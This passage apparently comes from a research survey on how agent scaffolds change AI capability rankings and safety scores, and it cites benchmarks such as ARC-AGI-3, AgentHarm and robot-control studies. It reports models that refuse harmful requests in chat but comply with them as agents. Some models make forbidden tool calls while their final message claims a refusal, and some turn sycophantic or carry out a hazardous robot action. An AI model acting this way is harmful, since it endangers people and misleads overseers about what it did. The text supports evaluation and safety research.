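Tool formats matter too. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on office and software tasks. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 65.1 points out of 100 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. OpenCode has a tool named "read" for opening files. Goose doesn't, but Qwen tried to call "read" or "read_file" there 68 times in 261 inspected runs. Other models opened the same files through Goose's command line. The missing tool explains only part of the gap, since in some runs Qwen reached the files but still never wrote a plan or finished the work.

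Context management can also remove information a model needs. In 38 of 237 inspected runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a scaffold called Nanobot replaced tool results with a notice before the model had seen them. In one run, the model kept rereading small pieces of source code and didn't start writing its repair until its 46th request.

Writing a full plan before acting helps some models and hurts others. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Gemini 3.1 Pro got its best results with a scaffold that requires such a plan. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved 22.6 percent of the easier questions with the same scaffold, about half its accuracy with its best scaffold.

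### One model in two scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the benchmark's developer, tested OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on non-public games in two scaffolds. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7 percent in the Standard harness and 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter harness.

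The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ in memory. In the Standard harness, the model has to decide what to keep in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
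| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. When both used the same setting, the gain was 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting.

OpenAI had explained the likely cause in July. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had to work out the game again every turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still in the record. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3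 to 38.3 percent.

These results don't show a ranking reversal. ARC Prize's post gives Provider Adapter scores for Astra only. The closest comparison is Sol, but OpenAI ran Sol's test itself, on different games and with its own version of the scaffold. Astra scores higher than Sol both with and without the extra memory.

News coverage often compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent.

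Claude Opus 5 might catch up with Astra in a different scaffold. It scored 30.16 percent in ARC Prize's test, but Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims 99.95 percent for the same model in the developer's own scaffold. If that unverified figure is right, Astra's lead of about 33 points in the common scaffold disappears when each model has a scaffold that suits it. Scores that close to 100 percent would not show which model is stronger.

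### Models crossed with scaffolds

To analyse results from several models in several scaffolds, *MedicalHarness* (2026) splits the variation in scores into four parts: the model, the scaffold, their interaction, and differences between repeated runs. The interaction for model m in scaffold h is

S(m,h) − (average of m) − (average of h) + (overall average)

It is positive when the model does better in that scaffold than the two averages predict.

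Yao and colleagues ran each of the 70 combinations once on 274 general tasks. The shares of variation below are calculated from their published scores. Because there were no repeat runs, the last column includes random variation.

| Models included | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| All except Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| The seven in the middle | 10% | 33% | 56% |

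Qwen's poor performance in two scaffolds accounts for most of the interaction between model and scaffold in the first row. The last row covers seven models whose averages are within 2 points of each other, so the choice of model explains very little of the variation. Whether the model or the scaffold matters more therefore depends largely on how much the models in the study differ.

The ranking often changed between scaffolds, but mostly among models with similar scores. Of the 45 pairs of models, 24 switched order at least once across the seven scaffolds, including all 21 pairs among the seven middle-ranked models. GPT-5.6 Sol came first in six scaffolds and finished 0.7 points behind GLM-5.3-Flash in the seventh.

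Chance could produce many of these changes. Among the middle seven, scores typically differ by about 1.9 points from what the two averages predict. Chance alone would produce a gap that large if a model's score on a single task typically varied by about 32 points between runs. This is possible, because breaking a safety rule turns a good score into zero, but nobody has measured the variation. In one of the clearest reversals, GLM-5.3-Flash led DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 4.7 points in the OpenClaw scaffold but trailed it by 4.7 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Even this pair stands out partly because it was picked from so many.

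Yao and colleagues ran a better test by picking the best scaffold for each model on some of the tasks and trying it on the rest. Compared with using one scaffold for all models, this changed the average score by at most 0.14 points but raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points. Most of the apparent fit between models and scaffolds therefore made no difference to average scores on new tasks, although some of it helped models complete tasks in full.

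The scoring rule also changed how the models ranked within a scaffold. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Sol had the highest average score of the ten models and Qwen had one of the lowest. When only fully completed tasks counted, Qwen came first with 28.8 percent and Sol came second to last with 23.0 percent.

### Larger gaps between models

Models that differ more in strength keep their order better across scaffolds. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times each. They ran every model in both Terminus-2, a general scaffold, and its own company's agent. After adjustment for benchmark difficulty, the best and worst models were 0.451 apart on a 0-to-1 scale, 5.2 times the gap of 0.087 between the best and worst scaffolds.

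That ratio partly reflects the choice of models, which ranged from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's agent also ran only that company's models, which limits the evidence on how models and agents interact.

Shi and colleagues then tested nine models, eight of which had not been in the first test, on 82 hard tasks. Seven of the nine ran in both Claude Code and Terminus-2, which gives 21 pairs of models to compare. Eighteen pairs kept their order, one was tied in Claude Code, and two reversed. Both reversals involved MiniMax M3, which solved three tasks in Claude Code and five in Terminus-2. The other two models in these pairs solved three or four in each scaffold, so they were only one or two tasks apart from MiniMax M3.

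In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, using more than one scaffold on several benchmarks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites some of the leaderboard's software-engineering results as evidence that the scaffold can matter more than the model. When a general-purpose scaffold replaced one designed for code, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 68 to 34 percent and GPT-5's from 46 to 12, but Sonnet led by 22 points with both scaffolds.

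A third model, o4-mini, lost nearly 48 points, so it must have scored at least about 48 percent in the first scaffold, slightly ahead of GPT-5. If it scored below about 60 percent there, it ended up behind GPT-5, and the two models' ranking reversed. The benchmark has only 50 tasks, so a 2-point lead is a single task.

Using later data from the same leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues could not tell whether models or scaffolds caused more variation overall. For individual tasks, they estimated an 84 percent probability that scaffolds caused more variation than models. Two scaffolds can therefore produce similar totals while solving different tasks. These results differ from Shi and colleagues' partly because the leaderboard pairs specialised scaffolds with general ones, which differ more from each other than two competent coding agents do.

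### Reversals that come from faults or spending

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* is a preregistered test of five models in three scaffolds on questions that need web search and file reading. On the 86 harder questions, GPT-5.5 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 7 points in ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting, but trailed it by about 4 points in a scaffold that plans first. ReAct had different tools, so the reversal may reflect the tools as well as the structure of the loop. The third scaffold, which splits the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, had the same tools as the planning scaffold, and GPT-5.5 led by 2 or 3 points in it. The order therefore reverses even between scaffolds with the same tools, but leads this small could be chance.

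Claude Opus 4.7's rank in the planner-actor-rater scaffold depends on how one counts the runs that failed because Anthropic's software could not read an error code. In ReAct, Opus scored 56 percent, well behind both rivals. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, it scored 84 percent, ahead of both, if those runs are left out, but about 70 percent, still behind, if they count as wrong answers. The fault was unrelated to the model's ability, but leaving the runs out means that the models did not answer quite the same questions.

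The study found a significant interaction between model and scaffold however it treated these failures. Its prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold was wrong for Anthropic's models on the harder questions. Yao and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their ten models, where those with higher averages varied less between scaffolds, so there is no general rule yet.

Some faults affect only certain models. Kapoor and colleagues describe an OpenAI update that removed one setting for o3 and o4-mini and broke several scaffolds that relied on it. An evaluator who missed this would have concluded that the two models were bad agents. On another benchmark, an instruction not to guess lowered the accuracy of some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, because they withheld correct answers they weren't sure of. Kapoor and colleagues also discarded one scaffold because its worked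 examples leaked data from the benchmark.

The tasks can be faulty too. Shi and colleagues had people check the hardest candidate tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, and about a third were broken. One test required exact log messages that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct program could fail it. A test like this favors any model that guesses the format, whereas a task that no model can pass lowers every score equally.

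Rankings also change when cost is counted. Yao and colleagues limited each run to 150 turns but did not limit its cost. Sol cost $0.95 per task in Nanobot and $0.32 in OpenClaw, where it also did better. In the GAIA study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs less per token than Opus, but on the easier questions in ReAct, each correct answer cost $0.44 with Sonnet and $0.24 with Opus, because Sonnet used more tokens and got fewer answers right.

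### One common scaffold or the best one for each model

ARC Prize argues for testing all models in the same minimal scaffold so that models from different companies can be compared like for like. It also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games in that scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* likewise favours keeping the scaffold fixed when comparing models, and recommends that evaluators disclose which one they used.

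OpenAI recommends testing a model with the settings OpenAI's own products use, since these match how people will use the model. A shared scaffold can also favor some models over others. One that discards hidden reasoning lowers a model's score more if the model does most of its thinking there. This may explain Astra's odd result in the Standard harness, where it scored 18 points higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the model may put more of its thinking into the notes that carry over, though ARC Prize doesn't explain the result.

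But choosing the best scaffold for each model favours models tested with more scaffolds. Suppose seven scaffolds suit a model equally well and each measured score has a chance error of 2 points. The highest of the seven scores will be about 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 1.1 points for the highest of two. The remedy is to choose the scaffold on one set of tasks and report the score on another, as Yao and colleagues did.

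The right approach depends on what the ranking is for. A company choosing an agent to install needs a ranking of complete systems, and Hardy and colleagues found that existing benchmarks provide one. The benchmarks' reliability is between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking combinations of model and scaffold, where 1 is perfect, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the models themselves. Adding tasks would do little to improve the model rankings, as on Online Mind2Web, but spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise their reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

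ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes the two scaffolds. For evaluators with less money, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* suggests running at least one alternative scaffold to check whether the result depends on the first one.

### Why a weak scaffold underestimates a model

Evaluators often want to know what a model could do after its release, for instance to decide whether it is safe to release. To find out, they need the model's score in the best scaffold that anyone will build. They can try only a few scaffolds, while users can keep improving theirs for as long as the model is available, so an evaluator's best score is a lower bound on that score, apart from chance and cheating. Evaluators call getting a model to show its full ability *elicitation*, and they call a score *under-elicited* if it falls short because of the test set-up.

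Limited elicitation can greatly lower a model's score. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites an earlier study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2 percent with more.

Under-elicitation can also distort the gaps between models. On Shi and colleagues' 82 hard tasks, the three strongest models gained the most from their own companies' agents. GPT-5.5 rose from 19.5 percent in Terminus-2, the common scaffold, to 28.0 percent in Codex, and Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 15.9 to 20.7 percent in Claude Code. GLM 5.2, the best of the other six, solved one task fewer in Claude Code than in Terminus-2. Terminus-2 preserved the order of the top models but understated their lead, partly because it offers only a command line, with no built-in tools for images or the web.

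Uneven scaffold tuning can also distort rankings. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of tasks it completes 50% of the time, based on how long they take humans. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, METR once spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and did less for the others. METR treats its published horizons as reasonable lower bounds, but these may be further below a model's real ability when its scaffold gets less tuning.

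METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's own scaffolds with the ones developers sell, using two models. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code and in METR's ReAct scaffold. GPT-5 ran in Codex and in METR's Triframe, in which several copies of the model propose actions and others rate them. METR then resampled the results many times. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent, so neither difference was statistically significant.

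METR also looked for reasons the companies' agents might have done badly. It read the runs in which they fell far behind and found that its scoring program had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. It also searched all the runs for cheating. Claude Code seemed to be still improving when its 8 million tokens ran out, so METR repeated that test with 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed.

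The agents may still do better in ordinary use, where a person checks the work and answers questions. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, though no user was there to respond. METR's early measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 does better in Triframe, so using either scaffold for both models would probably underestimate one of them.

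## Safety scores under agent scaffolds and repeated use

Safety benchmarks, too, mostly test bare models. The evaluator sends a prompt, reads the reply and records, for example, whether the model refused a harmful request or relied on a stereotype. The deployed system can behave differently because a scaffold adds instructions and tool descriptions to the model's input, and may split a task so that no single call contains the whole request. The scaffold also turns replies into actions, which can do harm even when the text looks harmless. And it calls the model so many times that behaviour too rare to appear in a test becomes likely in use.

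### The same questions through three scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put the same questions to six models directly and through three scaffolds. Gringras registered the hypotheses before collecting the data, first posted the study in March and revised it in October. The revised version analyses 60,112 scored answers to questions from four benchmarks:

- BBQ has 800 multiple-choice questions about social groups. Some passages don't contain the answer, and a biased model fills the gap with a stereotype.
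- TruthfulQA has 817 multiple-choice questions that tempt the model with common misconceptions.
- The sycophancy test has 500 multiple-choice opinion questions from users who reveal their own views. The safe answer resists the user's view.
- XSTest and OR-Bench together supply 375 prompts that a model should answer and 125 that it should refuse.

The ReAct scaffold gave the model a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the first answer, and the first copy could revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split each question into sub-questions, answered them in separate calls and combined the results in a final call.

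Averaged over all models and benchmarks, 75.9 percent of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1 percent with ReAct and 75.0 percent with the multi-agent scaffold. Both differences were within the 2-point margin that Gringras had chosen in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered the safe share by 7.3 points to 68.6 percent, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

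Map-reduce lowered the TruthfulQA score from 83.5 to 64.2 percent and the BBQ score by about 8 points, but it hardly changed the sycophancy score. The score on XSTest and OR-Bench rose by 8.4 points, partly because GPT-5.2 refused far fewer harmless prompts.

### How splitting a question changed it

Gringras recorded what each call in the map-reduce scaffold received. Multiple-choice options appeared in 75 of the 150 original inputs, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the calls that answered sub-questions. When the options were missing, these calls had to answer an open question, and the final call then had to match their answers to the options.

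Gringras measured the effect of format by giving five of the models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended versions scored 4.8 points higher on BBQ, 5.7 higher on TruthfulQA and 19.6 higher on sycophancy. Since the open-ended format raised scores and map-reduce lowered them, the map-reduce losses can't come simply from open-ended questions being harder. They may occur when the final call has to fit open-ended answers to fixed options, though the study didn't test this separately.

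A more direct experiment put the options back into every sub-question for 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions. The table shows the percentage of safe answers.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.5 | 78.5 | 93.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 | 73.0 | 79.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 84.5 | 67.0 | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.0 | 50.5 | 70.5 |
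| Llama 4 | 79.0 | 71.5 | 71.5 |

Restoring the options recovered 91 percent of Opus's loss, between 40 and 66 percent of the loss for GPT-5.2, Mistral and DeepSeek, and none of Llama's. The new prompts also told the model to consider the options, so that instruction may account for some of the recovery. Llama's rank also changed, from last when the models answered directly to third under map-reduce and fourth once the options were restored.

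The wording of a scaffold's internal prompts can affect safety scores more than the number of calls. In another experiment, Gringras sent BBQ questions through chains of four calls. No model's accuracy moved by more than 4 points when the instructions were nearly neutral. Instructions to check aggressively for bias lowered accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. When the passage contained the answer, the rate at which models answered that it couldn't be determined rose from 9.4 to 31.6 percent. Similarly aggressive checks for misconceptions raised all six models' scores on TruthfulQA. A developer who adds a safety review to an agent therefore can't assume it will raise every safety score.

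### Small averages and large opposite effects

The sycophancy test shows that an average can hide large differences. The table gives the percentage of answers that were not swayed by the user's view. Gringras excluded Gemini 3 Pro because a different Gemini model had answered the questions meant for it.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
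| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

Opus's loss and Llama's gain nearly cancel, so the average change is close to zero. Opus falls from first place to third. Three of the ten model pairs change order, but in two of those three the lead is less than 3 points in at least one of the two settings.

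One possible reason for the opposite effects is that some sub-questions repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinions. About half of Opus's sets of sub-questions did this, compared with a quarter of Llama's, and answers were more sycophantic when they did. Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and it is only a correlation.

The choice of scaffold explained 0.5 percent of the variance in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1 percent. The scaffold's share is small partly because each answer is scored yes or no. With about 74 percent of answers safe, the variance of single answers is 0.74 × 0.26, or 0.19. The averages for the four configurations (75.9, 75.1, 75.0 and 68.6 percent) have a variance of about 0.0009, which is less than half a percent of 0.19. A scaffold can therefore cause one extra failure in every 14 answers and still explain almost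 none of the variance. The scaffold's share also reflects only its average effect, so Opus's loss and Llama's gain add almost nothing to it.

A scaffold can change how models rank even when it has almost no effect on average. The multi-agent scaffold lowered the overall score by 0.8 points, but it raised Llama's by 3.8 and lowered GPT-5.2's and Mistral's by 3.9 each. Among the five models with results on all four benchmarks, this moved Llama from last place to a tie for second. Llama's new lead over GPT-5.2 is just 1.3 points, so it is safer to conclude only that the scaffold erased GPT-5.2's lead.

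Changing the question format can also change how models rank. On the 70 sycophancy questions that Gringras used in both formats, GPT-5.2 led Opus by 15 points with multiple choice and trailed by 15 with open answers. But Opus led by 6.5 points when the models directly answered the full set of 500 multiple-choice questions, so the choice of those 70 questions may explain part of the reversal.

The study has other limits. The gaps between multiple-choice and open-ended scores reflect a change in scoring as well as a change in the question, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open ones. Gringras used Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, to build most of the evaluation pipeline. Excluding Opus's results reduces the map-reduce effect from 7.3 to 5.6 points. The scaffolds were simple, with no web search or long-term memory. All four benchmarks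 measure proxies for safety, such as bias and sycophancy, and none tests whether a model deceives its developers or helps with weapons.

### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

Refusal of harmful requests is closer to what people worry about in agents. *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks with simulated tools, compares four models on agent tasks and on similar requests that need only a written answer.

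| Model | Refused in chat | Refused as agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.5% | 88.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93.2% | 86.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 50.0% |

All four models refused less often as agents than in chat, but their ranking stayed the same. The percentages are all multiples of 1/44, so each probably comes from 44 requests. If so, the three Claude models are only one to three requests apart. The evidence that GPT-4o ranks last is much stronger. The ranking did change with an attack prompt designed to bypass refusals. Claude 3 Opus refused more often than Haiku in chat (100% versus 72.7%) but less often as an agent (68.2% versus 90.9%).

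*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites a test by Kumar and colleagues in which a GPT-4o browser agent pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours after people had rewritten the prompts, although the model refused the same requests in chat. This result covers only one model, so it can't show whether models rank the same in chat and as agents. *SafeArena* (2025) compared several web agents and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6 percent of direct harmful requests while Qwen-2-VL-72B rarely refused any, but these figures come without chat results for comparison.

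In newer studies, the order often changes. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave AgentHarm's requests to eight open-weight models under three conditions. In the first, the models simply replied in text. In the second, they could see the relevant tools but were told to reply in prose. In the third, they were told to carry out the request with the tools. The table shows how often they refused.

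| Model | Chat | Tools visible, reply in prose | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |

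Of the 28 pairs of models, 11 change order between chat and tool use. The smaller Llama refused about 5 points more often than the larger one in chat, but 51 points less often with tools. Seven of the eight models refuse roughly 90 percent or more of requests in the chat test, which leaves little room for their scores to differ, and the differences appear only when the models can use tools.

Merely showing a model the tools lowered refusals in all eight cases. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the models' internal activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when tools were present. But when the activations indicated the same level of harm, the models were less likely to refuse with tools than in chat. So tools seem to reduce refusals even when the models detect harm. The comparison is imperfect because a language model judged the chat replies, while a program checked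 for the relevant tool calls.

### Unsafe actions, failed actions and missed hazards

A low rate of harmful actions can also mean that a model doesn't use its tools much. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, with and without tools. They counted a tool call as unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, for example by requesting protected data or skipping an authorisation.

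| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool calls | Unsafe after refusing in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |

Half of the ten model pairs changed order between chat and tool use. In chat, Qwen was nearly as safe as the best model, but it made by far the most unsafe tool calls. Command R made the fewest, though it called a tool for only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools for only 40 percent of harmless requests, compared with 83 percent for Llama. Its apparent safety may therefore disappear in a scaffold that gets it to use tools more.

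Scoring only the text misses another kind of failure, in which a model makes a forbidden tool call and then refuses in its final message. Cartagena and Teixeira found such cases in all six leading models they tested. System prompts that told the models to check for authorisation reduced unsafe calls but left 219 such cases. The share of runs without a forbidden call varied by 21 to 57 percentage points between system prompts, depending on the model, so a safety ranking may apply only to the system prompt used in the test.

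Refusals can also fall without a rise in harmful answers. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna explicitly refused 46.0 percent of direct harmful requests on its own and 8.7 percent inside DrugAgent, a scaffold for scientific work. The share of requests that led to a harmful answer fell from 2.7 to 1.3 percent. Under an automated attack, GPT-5.2's refusals rose from 10 to 40 percent of 50 requests inside CACTUS, another scientific scaffold, and successful attacks fell from 56 to 36 percent.

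When the action is physical, the model also has to recognise the hazard. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on five harmful robot tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73 percent of requests for written instructions but only 19 percent when they saw camera images and moved a simulated robot's grippers. Six of them then controlled a real robot in the same way and refused in 18 percent of 612 trials.

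GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol looked safer in text than the other four models as a group but were less safe as robot controllers. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request and GPT-6 Sol refused 76 percent, but neither refused any of their 201 trials on the real robot. The other four models refused about 64 percent of text requests and about 27 percent of robot trials, as calculated from the published totals.

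Poor perception explains part of this reversal. One task asked the robot to stab a doll, and both Sol models sometimes described the doll as a bag. But GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the stab in every simulated trial, even when its prompt listed the objects. It refused every text request with the same list. Each task had only one wording and the samples were small, so the exact rates are less certain than the overall drop.

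### Rare behaviour over many calls

Even the largest of these studies scored only about 10,000 answers per model, while a deployed system may make millions of calls. If a behaviour has probability p in each call, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent calls is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is the formula for pass@k with harm in place of success. For a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000:

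| Calls | Chance of at least one occurrence | Expected occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 100 |

If a model's failure rate per call, p, is 1 in 10,000, a test of 1,000 calls will most likely find no failures. After n calls without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on p is about 3/n, so an evaluator needs around 30,000 calls without a failure to conclude that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. A million calls in use could still produce about 100 failures.

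Calls in an agent's run aren't independent, because each call's input includes the results of earlier ones. Suppose a model fails once per 10,000 calls on average. A test of 10,000 calls has a 63 percent chance of showing at least one failure if failures are independent, but only about a 10 percent chance if they always come in groups of ten within a run. A test with no failures is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same number of independent calls would give, and evaluators should count separate runs.

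Repetition can also reverse a safety ranking. Suppose model A has a 1 percent chance of complying with any harmful request on each attempt. Model B always refuses 95 percent of the requests but has a 40 percent chance of complying with each of the others on each attempt. With one attempt per request, A refuses 99 percent and B refuses 98 percent, so A looks safer. If a user can make each request 100 times, A complies at least once with 63 percent of them and B with 5 percent.

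*AgentHarm* offers weak evidence that two models' safety ranking can reverse over repeated attempts. Under an attack prompt, GPT-4o had an average harm score of 70.7 percent and Mistral Large 2 had 67.4, where a higher score means that the model completed more of the harmful task. When only the most harmful of five attempts was counted, Mistral scored 90.8 and GPT-4o 83.7. Mistral's results varied by 8.5 points, so its lower average could be due to chance. Sampling settings can also change how often a model refuses, which is another reason to test with the deployed system's settings.

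Testing directly for every rare failure would take too many calls, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed predicting them from smaller tests. Each query has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. An average over queries can hide the few most likely to produce that behaviour, much as KataGo's high rating hid the positions it misjudged. Jones and colleagues therefore track the largest probabilities, which they found grow predictably with the number of queries.

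Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 0.1 percent among 100 queries, 0.4 percent among 1,000 and 1.6 percent among 10,000. If it keeps growing fourfold with each tenfold increase in queries, it will reach about 26 percent among a million. At least one user will then probably send a query that produces the behaviour about a quarter of the time, although no query in the test produced it more than 1.6 percent of the time.

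Jones and colleagues report that they could forecast behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis and power-seeking actions at up to 1,000 times the number of queries tested. These forecasts assume that later queries resemble the tested ones. A scaffold that rewrites the input or adds tools breaks this assumption, so evaluators should measure elicitation probabilities in the deployed configuration.

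### What developers and institutes test

According to Gringras, the leading developers already use scaffolds when they test for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, was the first such framework to include them, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. But the scores for bias, truthfulness and similar behaviour in the documents that accompany new models still come from direct calls. Gringras also notes that neither the European Union's AI Act nor NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmarks from the US standards institute, requires safety tests with scaffolds or in more than one question format.

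This difference in practice makes some sense, because an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities can try to build the strongest scaffold available, but no single scaffold is the worst case for every model's safety behaviour. Map-reduce, for example, made Opus more sycophantic and Llama less so. An evaluator of safety behaviour therefore has to test the combination of model, prompts and scaffold that people will use, and test it again when any part changes.

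Gringras recommends reporting benchmark results in both question formats, testing models meant for agents in at least one scaffold that splits tasks, and checking which safety instructions reach each model call. Testing every possible scaffold is impractical, but a developer usually knows which ones its own products use.

Testing the whole system also measures the effect of safeguards outside the model. Cartagena and Teixeira added software that blocked forbidden tool calls and removed private data from the tools' output. All six models leaked less private information with this software, but they attempted forbidden calls just as often.
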